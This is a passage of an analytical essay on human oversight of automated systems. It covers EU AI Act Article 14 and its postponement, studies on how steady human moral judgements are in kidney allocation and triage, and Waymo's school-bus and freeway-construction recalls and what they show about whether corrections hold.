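
The tracing condition is harder to engineer. Suryana also studied users of Tesla's partially automated driving systems and ran experiments in a driving simulator. Recorded behaviour captured some aspects of tracking in particular encounters but could not establish tracing. A log can show that a driver braked, but not whether the driver understood the system or felt responsible for it. Crash counts have the same limitation, so a developer could reduce crashes without anyone being able to answer for the next death.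 One proposition Suryana submitted with the dissertation is that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control".

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and its setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

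- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- interpret its output and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use it at all;
- interrupt it so that it comes to a safe stop.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article does not specify who must answer for a death. It also relies on people supervising well, and whether they do is a question for evidence.

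The oversight duty had not taken effect by early December 2026. It was due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed it in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the regulation came into force on July 27, six days before the original deadline. The duty is now due to apply from December 2, 2027 to a list of sensitive uses that includes emergency patient triage, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

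Article 14 does not apply directly to cars. Vehicle laws are on a separate list of product laws, and most of the Act's high-risk rules do not apply to products on that list. The Commission must instead take those rules into account when it writes new vehicle regulations. The European Parliament wanted to move every product law to this list, which would have largely exempted medical devices as well. The Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations omnibus on AI* (2026) recorded in April that no member state supported such a radical change. The final regulation moved machinery law to the list. It also allows the Commission to limit the oversight duty for other products where sectoral law gives equivalent protection.

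The transitional rules give providers an awkward incentive to leave old systems unchanged. If a type of system is already on the market before its deadline, the provider can keep supplying it without meeting the new duties until its design changes significantly. A supplier of triage software could therefore put off the oversight duty by leaving an old program uncorrected.

### Control before the moment of decision

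One objection to this view is that a person cannot decide in 200 milliseconds. A driver needs about a second just to react, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres in that time. Requiring a person to make the decision would rule out driverless cars and implanted defibrillators.

Supporters can reply that people exercise control beforehand, through design and limits on use. The doctor who sets a defibrillator does this for one known patient. A company or city can do it for a fleet of cars by limiting their speed near schools or keeping them off streets where nobody has tested them. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven's conditions allow for this, since the responsible person can be a designer or an operator.

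Deciding in advance can also change how people behave, because they can know what a machine will do. For this reason, Francis and Karhu, in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, reject the idea that engineers should always program a machine to do what a person ought to do in the same circumstances. If everyone knew that a fleet of vehicles would swerve into a wall to avoid anyone who ran into the road, some people might run out on purpose. A programmer might then be justified in ruling out a swerve that would be right for a single driver on one occasion.

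This reply makes the view nearly the same as fixing rules in advance, because people who exercise control before the journey set a policy for cases they have not seen. The remaining difference is that the tracing condition requires somebody to understand the network well enough to answer for what it does, whereas a legislature can require cars to give human life the highest priority without any of its members knowing how a particular network will carry that out. If nobody understands a large end-to-end system that well, its developer must restrict its use until someone does, even if it has a better crash record than human drivers. Supporters of counting deaths would release it, because more people would die during the delay.

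## Are human moral judgements steady and sound enough to teach from?

Anyone who is responsible for a machine has to judge whether it behaved well. Voters and ethicists make similar judgements when they give verdicts, legislators make them when they write rules, and someone who counts deaths still has to decide how many injuries are as bad as one death. All of them need moral judgements that are steady and sound. A judgement is steady if the same person gives the same answer to the same case on another day. It is sound if it depends on the facts that matter and no others. Researchers can test steadiness by asking twice, but to test soundness they need some standard other than the judgement itself.

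### The same kidney patients on another day

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested how steady people's moral judgements are, using kidney choices much like those in Freedman and colleagues' survey. Participants read about two invented patients and chose which should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient: number of dependent children, years of life the transplant would add, years on the waiting list, weekly hours of work the patient could manage afterwards, drinks a day before diagnosis, convictions for violent crime, weight, and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Each session had 60 choices and took about 22 minutes. Participants completed up to five sessions, on average about two days apart.

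Six of the choices came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and swapped the patients' sides of the screen to make the repeats harder to recognize. In the two easiest cases, seven of the eight facts favoured one patient and the eighth favoured the other. In the two hardest, four facts favoured each patient. One of these pitted a patient with nine years on the waiting list and no convictions against a patient with four children, two convictions and more years of life to gain.

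The results come from the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. For each repeated case, Keswani and colleagues defined a person's usual answer as the one given at least half the time, and counted departures from it. The average departure rate was between 6% and 20%, depending on the case, and answers were steadiest in the two easiest cases. People who took more facts into account were less steady, and people who took longer to decide were slightly less steady, which gives some reason to doubt that telling raters to think harder would fix the problem.

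The participants were members of the public making choices with no consequences, and transplant doctors may be steadier. The sessions covered only a week or two, and Keswani and colleagues expect that people might change more over longer periods.

### What a 20% departure rate does to training data

A person who departs from their usual answer to a two-option dilemma 20% of the time will contradict themselves more often than that. If they see the same dilemma twice and answer independently each time, their answers match when both are the usual one (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are the other one (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). They therefore agree with themselves only 68% of the time.

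The measure also makes people's judgements look steadier than they are. Someone who completed three sessions saw each repeated case six times. If that person had answered by tossing a coin, the more frequent answer would have made up about 66% of the six on average. A score of 80% is therefore closer to the result of coin-tossing than to a score of 100%.

A developer can reduce the problem by asking the same question several times and keeping the majority answer.

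| How often a person gives their usual answer | Agreement between two showings | Chance that the majority of three showings is the usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 89% | 99% |
| 90% | 82% | 97% |
| 80% | 68% | 90% |

For the cases where people's judgements are least steady, asking each person three times and using the majority answer cuts the share of training answers that contradict the person's usual view from 20% to about 10%. This triples the cost of collecting answers, and it only identifies the person's usual view, which may be wrong.

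Unsteady judgements also limit what a test of the finished machine can show. A program that had learned this person's usual answers perfectly would match only 80% of their new ones. Even a program that matched 75% would agree with the person more often than the person agrees with themselves. A developer who kept correcting the program to bring it up to 100% would be training it on the person's slips.

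Inconsistent answers do less harm to voting schemes. Suppose that 60 of 100 voters usually prefer the older of two patients, 40 usually prefer the younger, and everyone gives their usual answer 80% of the time. On average, 48 of the first group and 8 of the second choose the older patient, who wins 56 to 44. The margin shrinks but the winner stays the same, as Noothigattu and colleagues expected.

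A majority vote can go wrong if one side wavers more. Suppose 55 of 100 voters lean towards the older patient but choose that patient only 75% of the time, while the other 45 choose the younger patient 95% of the time. The older patient gets 43.5 votes on average and usually loses, even though most voters lean towards that patient. Whether this is a mistake depends on why people waver. A voter who wavers may not care much about the choice, or may see better than the others how hard it is.

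### People whose priorities shift

The Bradley-Terry formula allows for some wavering between options with close scores, but it assumes that the scores don't change. To test this, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session and compared that person's models. Models from sessions further apart tended to agree less, but the correlation was weak (−0.12), and some people changed far more than others.

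The researchers then divided participants at the midpoint on both measures, the steadiness of their answers and of the models fitted to them. They found 147 people who were steady on both and 153 who were unsteady on both. Neural networks trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group than for the steady group. GPT-2, an older language model that the researchers trained on everyone's pooled answers, had a gap of only 5 points, but it predicted every group less accurately than the personal models did.

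Keswani and colleagues trained a model on a person's choices in one session and tested it on that person's later choices. For the group that was unsteady on both measures, the model's errors increased with the number of choices since training, in three of the four sessions they tried. Random slips alone would keep the error rate about the same over time, so the increase suggests that these people's priorities were changing. The weights fitted to their choices also shifted considerably from session to session.

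Changes in people's moral judgements matter for any machine that learns from one person or a small panel, such as a robot that learns its duties from a single moral judge. A fleet trained on a panel's answers in January may no longer match the panel's answers in March. The developer can't tell from the mismatch alone whether the machine needs correcting.

### Two raters and a car that never swerved left

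In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether human feedback would teach a simulated car to minimize casualties. They wrote 200 scenarios in which braking could not prevent a collision and the car could stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. A codebook identified the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians. Separately, two people from a college who had not studied ethical theory compared pairs of outcomes and picked the more ethical one. A reward model trained on their choices supplied 70% of the car's reward, and fixed safety constraints supplied the rest.

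Mbrice and colleagues tested the trained car on 40 scenarios they had held back, and it chose the casualty-minimizing action in 17 (42.5%). When they trained the car on rewards from the simulated environment instead of human feedback, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They concluded that their raters had rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving more people, and that the car had faithfully learned ethics as people practise it.

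The evidence is too thin for that conclusion. The researchers acknowledge that two raters cannot represent people in general, and they kept no statistics on how consistently their graders applied the codebook. The two percentages also measure different things. The 90.3% is the highest point on one method's training curve, while the other figure is a test result. No whole number of the 40 test cases gives 90.3%, since 36 is 90% and 37 is 92.5%.

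The car trained on human feedback also never swerved left, which was the correct action in 100 of the 200 scenarios. Someone who admires self-sacrifice, or who dislikes redirecting harm, has no reason to accept swerves to the right and reject swerves to the left. A fault in training is a simpler explanation. It would also explain why the car departed from the rule in about half the scenarios, since never swerving left made that inevitable. A program that always swerved left, regardless of the scenario, would have been correct in 50% of the full set.

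Mbrice and colleagues tried to rule out a general training fault by teaching the same system a second rule, under which the right action was always to stay on course. The system learned this rule reliably, but that only shows it could learn to give one answer to everything, whereas the casualty rule required it to tell situations apart. They could distinguish a training fault from a real moral preference by adding a mirror image of every scenario, with left and right swapped. A car with a real moral preference would mirror its answers too, while one with a training fault would probably keep avoiding the left.

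Even if the result were free of methodological problems, low agreement with the casualty-counting rule would not show whether the rule or the raters' judgement was sound. The rule is morally contested, and the German ethics commission rejected programming that would sacrifice one person to save several. Low agreement would give a developer who wants a casualty-minimizing car a reason not to train it on these raters' preferences.

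### Language models that rarely hesitate

Keswani and colleagues made people choose one patient or the other, so some of the wavering they recorded may have been indecision that people had no other way to express. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) looked at indecision directly by comparing language models with people's answers from earlier kidney studies. In 14 choices between patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependants, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority. For the eight models compared, the figure was between 0.2% and 6.2%.

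The comparison is not quite like for like, because the human figure comes from different people disagreeing and the models' figures come from asking one model repeatedly. Dickerson and colleagues defend it by arguing that hospitals and patients would put the same question to one model many times. If nearly a fifth of people's answers go against the majority and the model's almost never do, its users will not learn that people disagree about the question.

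Another test gave respondents a third option, to flip a coin. People used it across most of the cases, but the models seldom did. Replacing the coin flip with phrases such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or a request for more information made little difference for most models.

The models agreed with people when one patient was better off on every count. In contested cases, most models often favoured the patient whom the majority of people had turned down. They gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and hours of work, and less to time on the waiting list. On the eight patient profiles from Freedman and colleagues' survey, two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of that patient's drinking or health. No developer is known to have chosen this strict priority. People in the survey also favoured the young, but not in every case.

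Dickerson and colleagues then corrected four open models by training them further on human answers. They used data from 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs of patients, with 30 pairs for training and 10 for testing. Qwen-3-14B did best, and its accuracy in predicting people's choices rose from 58.0% to 76.7%. A decision tree (a simple chain of yes-or-no questions) fitted to the same data reached 77.6%.

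With the coin toss included, Qwen-3-14B improved from 45.2% to 65.8%. None of the models had chosen the coin before training. Afterwards they chose it often, but more than 60% of their coin tosses came in cases where the person had made a decision, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had tossed the coin. The models had learned that people hesitate, but not in which cases, so a doctor who took a model's coin toss as a sign of a hard case would usually be misled.

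Some of a program's errors in predicting people's moral judgements may come from the human answers it learns from. If someone torn between two patients picks one on Monday and chooses to toss a coin on Wednesday, no program can reliably predict which answer will appear in the test. But developers most need people's answers to hard cases, since nobody has to train a machine to prefer a patient who ranks higher on every criterion.

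### Agreement about blame, disagreement about the kidney

A machine can agree with people on one moral question and disagree on another. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 language models on kidney cases from an earlier study of human participants. Seven of the models ran both with and without extended reasoning, for 19 configurations in total. Each case paired a patient who had no history of harmful habits with one who had drunk heavily, smoked, used drugs or, in some cases, eaten badly.

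People and models agreed that the second patient was responsible for the habit, with average ratings of 4.42 and 4.43 on a five-point scale. But when only one patient could have the kidney, 67.6% of people gave it to the patient without the habit. Models with extended reasoning did so 9.4% of the time, and models without it did so 24.7% of the time. Most models preferred to decide at random. Models also rated deciding on the basis of the habit as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale.

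The preference for chance seems to contradict the finding by Dickerson and colleagues that models hardly ever chose to toss a coin. Hosseini and colleagues tested whether the wording of the option explained the difference and found that it didn't. They attribute the difference to the cases. Their two patients were identical apart from the habit, whose medical effects they had equalized, so a model that disregarded the habit had no other basis for choosing between them. Dickerson and colleagues' patients also differed in age and dependants. Hosseini and colleagues used newer models too, which may explain some of the difference.

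Extended reasoning did not bring the models' allocations closer to people's, although it raised the responsibility that most model families assigned to the patient. When models chose at random, their written reasoning usually recognised the patient's responsibility but gave fairness as the reason to disregard it. Written reasons are weak evidence of how a model decides, but here the separate fairness ratings agree with them.

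Whether this gap is an error depends on whether blame should affect medical care, and Hosseini and colleagues note that there is no consensus that it should. A developer who treated the human majority as correct would train the models to penalize patients for their habits. The models would then agree with the majority more often, but many people would think the models' judgement had got worse.

The study also gives a reason to doubt the human answers. In some versions the patient had known that the habit could damage the kidneys, and in others the patient had not known and could not easily have found out. People's ratings of responsibility and fault hardly changed between the two, but nearly every model configuration assigned much less responsibility to the patient who had not known. Blaming both patients about equally is hard to defend, so the models look sounder than the people on this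 point. Correcting the models to match people would remove a distinction that most moral traditions regard as important.

### Labels that move patients down the queue

Emergency triage allows a firmer test of soundness, because researchers can find out which patient later got worse. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a study by the emergency physician Philip Jarrett and colleagues, who used emergency department records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. They matched patients in pairs. Both patients in a pair had seemed equally ill on arrival, but only one later deteriorated. The researchers asked three open-source language models which patient was more likely to deteriorate and should come first.

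Given neutral clinical information, all three models picked the patient who later deteriorated at rates well above chance. The researchers then added a detail to that patient's summary and asked again, testing 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons, according to Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department made the choices worse with every model and both sets of records, and reversed a correct choice in up to 9.4% of comparisons. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies reversed a correct choice in up to 9.5%. Adding race, language or insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

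Jarrett and colleagues also compared neutral and stigmatizing descriptions. The stigmatizing versions did more harm every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. UT Southwestern's examples of the two versions differ in content as well as tone, although Alexander treats them as different ways of putting the same idea. "Opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" describes someone in treatment, while "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today" describes someone who injected a few hours ago. We therefore cannot attribute the size of the effect to tone alone. Still, recent heroin use is if anything a reason to see a patient sooner, so it is hard to justify moving that patient back on medical grounds.

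The frequent-visitor result has a similar complication. The researchers added the label to a patient they already knew would get worse, so any drop in that patient's priority counted as harm. If frequent visitors are on average less likely to deteriorate, giving the label some weight might be right across a whole waiting room. A hospital would have to check its own records of patient outcomes to find out. The study was also a controlled experiment that compared patients two at a time, and the results varied a good deal between models.

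Emergency staff are known to take patients less seriously when colleagues have labelled them frequent visitors. The researchers suggest that models pick up this attitude from clinical language, though the experiment did not trace where the models had learned it. If the researchers are right, the models acquired the prejudice from people, and correction by the same people might not remove it.

Past triage scores have faults. HealthDay's *Over-, Undertriage in ED Common for Children With Behavioral Health Symptoms* (2026) reported on children's visits to 15 American emergency departments. In the 74,564 visits with usable data, staff rated urgency correctly in 34.4%, too high in 57.1% and too low in 8.5%. Hispanic children's odds of being rated too low were 1.46 times those of white children. If staff rated 8 in 100 white children too low, they would rate about 11 in 100 comparable Hispanic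 children too low.

These figures do not describe triage in general, because behavioural symptoms are hard to assess and a score that is too high is safer than one that is too low. But for this group, a program that copied the staff perfectly would be wrong about two visits in three. Jennifer Hoffmann, who led the study, suggested that automated tools might make the scores more objective. That could work if developers trained the tools on what later happened to the children, since tools trained on the staff's scores would reproduce the pattern she wants to remove.

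### Machines that change their judges

People can pass their faults to the machines they teach, but machines can also influence people's moral judgements. In a 2023 experiment, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues showed people moral advice written by ChatGPT, either for or against sacrificing one person to save five, and then asked them whether the sacrifice was right. People's judgements moved towards the advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Most said they would have reached the same judgement without it. ChatGPT gave opposite advice when the researchers asked it the same question more than once.

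In experiments published in 2025, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot showed that a bias can pass from people to a machine and back, growing along the way. They asked people whether the faces in a group looked more sad or more happy overall, and people chose sad about 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose sad about 65% of the time. New participants who worked with the network also began to lean towards sad, and did so more than people who had worked with other people. Reading faces is not a moral judgement, and an accurate program in the same series of experiments improved people's judgements. But the loop required only a small bias, a machine that exaggerated it and people who deferred to the machine, none of which is specific to faces.

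Such influence can make correction look more successful than it is. In an invented example, doctors judging 100 triage decisions by themselves would disagree with the program about 20 of them. But the hospital shows them the program's choice first, and they accept it in 5 of those 20 cases. Recorded agreement is 85% instead of 80%, although the program has not changed and no patient is better off. If the developer retrains the program on these verdicts, the 5 doubtful choices go into the training data labelled as approved by doctors.

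A developer can limit the damage by recording people's verdicts before they see the machine's. This becomes harder when people use such machines every day, because earlier advice will already have influenced their views.

### When a change of mind is an improvement

People who want machines to learn from human judgement can fairly reply that steadiness is not a virtue in itself, since a bigot can be steady. People who meet unfamiliar cases often start with a rough idea of what matters and improve it as they go. Someone might begin by counting a criminal record against a kidney patient, notice after 50 choices that they are punishing the patient a second time, and stop. Their later answers would contradict their earlier ones, and a machine should learn from the later ones.

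Some of Keswani and colleagues' results fit this account. People with steady answers tended to use fewer facts as the sessions went on, and to rely more on the one they considered most important. They may have been discovering what they really thought. But Keswani and colleagues point out that tired people do the same thing, because concentrating on one fact saves effort. If the participants were tired, their earlier answers, which took more facts into account, are the better ones to learn from.

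The choices alone cannot show which of the two explanations is correct. Suppose a participant picks the patient without convictions in the first two sessions and the patient with convictions in the last three. The participant may have stopped counting criminal records, or may have stopped reading past the first line about each patient. Both would produce the same choices and the same fitted weights. A long record helps to distinguish a lasting change from random slips, because slips go back and forth, but boredom and growing prejudice can last as long as moral learning.

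When someone's moral judgements change, developers can give recent answers more weight, which suits a person who is learning, or use training methods that tolerate errors, which suits a person who is careless. If they choose wrongly, extra weight on recent answers would teach the machine a tired person's shortcuts, and treating every change as an error would discard the new answers of someone who realised they had been unfair.

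Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need people's reasons as well as their choices, which is also the argument for correcting a machine by telling it which duty it neglected. But reasons are an imperfect guide too. The participants who finished all five sessions ranked the eight facts by influence and explained how they had decided, and their accounts did not always match the priorities the researchers inferred from their choices. It would help to show people their own conflicting answers when they are rested, and ask which one they stand by and why. Someone who has changed their mind about how much criminal records should count can explain the change and apply it to a new pair of patients, but someone who had stopped reading will probably just pick again.

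## Do corrections made after an incident hold in new situations?

When developers correct a machine after an incident, the correction has to work in new cases, because the next bus, road or patient will differ in some way from the one in the incident report. Waymo's driverless taxis provide some of the best evidence on whether this happens. The company's recall notices describe each defect and its remedy, and cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded what the taxis did after the remedy.

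### A duty to get out of the way

All 50 American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for these buses and then drove on while the arm was still out.

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. On August 20, 2025, it released software that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way, and most of the fleet was using it by mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car then, in Waymo's words, "reasoned that it should proceed".

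Both duties were sensible, and the duty to make way had been in the software before without causing this behaviour. The car acted on the wrong one because of a factual error, treating a school bus that was letting children off as if it needed a clear path.

Waymo dates the first known case to September 22, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and drove on too soon. On the same day in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo stopped at a side street, then drove around the front of a school bus and down its left side while students were getting off. The regulator, NHTSA, learned of the Atlanta incident from a media report and opened an investigation on October 17. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says it was highly likely that similar incidents had happened before, because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week.

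Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. A company committee ordered an urgent software fix on October 30, and every affected car had it by November 17. Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 5 and filed it on December 10. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations dated between September 25 and November 14, and reported no collisions. With the fix, a car no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over staying still for a school bus.

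### How a new prediction can reverse a decision

An invented example shows how a change in prediction can do this. A car has stopped for a school bus. If it drives past, it has a 1 in 500 chance of hitting a child. The planner's penalty for hitting a child is 10,000, so the expected penalty for driving past is 20. Staying may block the bus, which has a penalty of 50.

| Version of the software | Estimated chance that the car is blocking the bus | Cost of staying | Cost of driving past | Decision |
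|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 5 | 20 | Stay |
| New prediction method | 60% | 30 | 20 | Drive past |
| New method, score for hitting a child doubled | 60% | 30 | 40 | Stay |
| The same, with a more confident prediction | 90% | 45 | 40 | Drive past |

The car ranks harms the same way in the first two rows, but its decision changes once the estimated chance of blocking the bus passes 40%. The engineers who changed the prediction method would have had no reason to think they were changing how the car treats children, and an auditor who compared the two lists of scores would have found no difference.

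Doubling the score for hitting a child solves the problem until the estimate passes 80%. An engineer who corrects the car this way therefore has to guess how wrong its future predictions might be.

A strict priority removes the need to guess. The car first compares its options on the school bus rule. Driving past breaks the rule and staying does not, so the car stays, whether the estimated chance of blocking the bus is 10% or 100%. It considers the duty to make way only when its options are equal on the school bus rule, for example when it decides how far back to stop. This correction would still hold after any later change in how the car predicts the bus's movements.

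One drawback is that the waiting car will not move past the bus to let an ambulance through, even if the children are all safely on the pavement.

A strict priority also works only if the car recognizes that the rule applies. Suppose the car applies the rule only when it estimates at least a 90% chance that the bus's lights are flashing. If low sun reduces that estimate to 80%, the car goes back to the weighted sum and may drive past. After the correction, the decision depends completely on the car's estimate of whether the lights are flashing, instead of its estimate of what the bus driver intends.

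Waymo's filing gives the new order of the two duties but doesn't describe how the software enforces it. The software could give the higher-ranked duty strict priority or just more weight.

### Austin's count after the fix

Austin's school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By November 20, 2025, the district had recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. One car drove on just after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

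Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed the company to ask whether it had paused or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to pause. It believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer, said the updates had made the cars "better than human drivers in this important area" (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025).

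The district's lawyer pointed out that five of the violations came after November 5, when Waymo told the district that its updates were in place. These five are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo was still sending it to cars until November 17. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four later violations, on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12, which brought the total to 24. These are harder to explain, because every car had had the new software for more than three weeks by December 11.

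In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven school buses of different makes. Waymo brought two cars and tested them for four hours. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," said Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transport director.

Travis Pickford of the district's police compared Waymo with human drivers. Waymo received only 24 of the more than 7,000 violations the district issued that school year, but about 98% of the people who received one in the first semester did not receive a second. By this measure Waymo learned much more slowly than people do, though the comparison is unfair to the company because a fleet encounters far more school buses than one person does. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Peña put Waymo's encounters at thousands a week across the country.

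A fairer comparison would divide violations by the number of stopped buses each group of drivers encountered. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Koopman mentions a rough calculation of this kind, in which Waymo came out perhaps ten times worse than human drivers. Waymo says its vehicles do better than humans. Without a count of those encounters in Austin, outsiders cannot tell who is right.

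On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a remedy worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the agency did so because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The query does not mean that NHTSA has found the fix inadequate.

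### A failed fix, a different cause or closer watching

The fix may have failed, so that cars still recognized the bus and its signals but moved to get out of the way. Or the fix may have worked, and something else made cars pass buses. The cars may also have passed buses less often than before, while people caught more of the cases.

The clearest evidence is for a different cause, wrong information from a human. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal board that investigates transport accidents, a Waymo stopped for a school bus on January 12, 2026, and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active, and the assistant wrongly answered no. Even a car that ranked its duties perfectly would have driven on after that answer.

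Other evidence suggests a second cause from the start. Waymo attributed the fault to software that most of its cars received in mid-September. But Austin recorded its first violation in August, in the first week of classes, and Atlanta's schools counted six cases from May to November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Hafezizadeh also said that some cars did not stop at all before reaching the bus, whereas Waymo's filing is about cars that stopped or were stopping and then moved off.

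The numbers don't match either. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reported that Austin alone had issued 20 citations by December 1. In a filing nine days later, Waymo linked 12 to the fault. Either it had not traced the remaining citations or it had traced them to something else. Waymo later told Fox 7 Austin that it was collecting data with the district on "various light patterns and conditions". Engineers would want that data if the cars were failing to recognize the bus's signals, a problem that reordering the cars' duties would not fix.

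Closer scrutiny could explain part of NHTSA's count. Austin's cameras were running before the recall, so they cannot account for a rise after it, but NHTSA's investigation gave people a reason to search for incidents they would otherwise have missed. Most violations in Austin's public tally, which runs to mid-January, came before the fix was complete. Most in NHTSA's count came after it, so the agency must have included many incidents from later months, other places or Waymo's own records. NHTSA keeps its total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post about the agency's filing.

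Even if most incidents happened after the fix, the cars did not necessarily get worse. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix and 30 in the 36 school weeks after it. Then 60% came after the fix, but the rate fell from 2.2 a week to 0.8. If monitoring improved after the fix, a larger share of incidents would have been caught, so the true fall would be larger. The December violations were still failures, because the cameras recorded cars that did pass buses.

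Waymo's clean record since March is encouraging but incomplete evidence that the correction held. The period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A citation also requires a camera or a witness, and the first case in Waymo's own filing did not lead to one.

No public evidence yet shows a car with the new software making the original mistake. If the later violations really had a different cause, the correction to the car's ranking may have held even though the car kept illegally passing stop arms. Engineers would need to know this, because adjusting the ranking again would not help, but a parent at the bus stop would see the same violation either way.

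Koopman also argued that if the behaviour was old, Waymo had failed to notice it or act on it, and if it was new, the company's earlier millions of safe miles were evidence about different software. Waymo says the behaviour was new, which would mean that a routine update had made some of the evidence from those miles out of date.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. On April 11, 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix failed to recognize signs marking a ramp as closed and drove into a construction zone. Five more did so on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them.

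On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. The April correction did not prevent this. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Elliot Slade, who rode in a Waymo that drove through a construction zone that month, described seeing signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and said the car "sped up".

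Waymo stopped freeway service the next day and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explains that the cars had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway dangers, had not recognized the construction zone, or both. A car that detects the cones but drives between them to avoid something else has ranked two dangers wrongly. Correcting that ranking would not help a car that fails to recognize the zone, because its error is factual.

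In the first version of the filing, sent to NHTSA on June 17, Waymo promised improvements in general terms. The July 2 version is more specific. The new software recognized construction zones better, gave them more weight against other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures and to let remote assistants do more if a car entered one. This correction was broader than the one for school buses because it addressed both recognition and ranking, and added a fallback in case both failed.

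Waymo began returning its taxis to freeways on June 25, and all its driverless cars had the new software by June 29. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on July 29. In August the company expanded its service area in Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego.

On November 5, three Waymo taxis entered an active construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were driving ahead of traffic to slow it down (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state as an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department noted that Waymo had already taken corrective action after similar incidents in May. Waymo replied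 that nobody had been hurt in the construction zone and that no car had hit anything. It also suspended freeway service in its other markets.

The evidence for a failed fix is stronger here than in the school bus case. The cars did the same thing again on the same kind of road, while running software that Waymo had written to prevent it. Closer watching doesn't explain this well, since people would notice a driverless taxi among construction workers at any time. The cars were probably covering more freeway miles after the August expansion, so three incursions in November might be a lower rate than seven in May, which would mean the fix partly worked. Waymo had not publicly explained the November incursions in any detail, so they may also have had a new cause.

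The traffic break exposed a narrower gap in Waymo's summer update, which had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. An officer slowing traffic elsewhere has the same authority and faces much the same danger. A human driver who had learned to respect police cars beside roadworks would not need to be taught separately to respect them in a traffic break.

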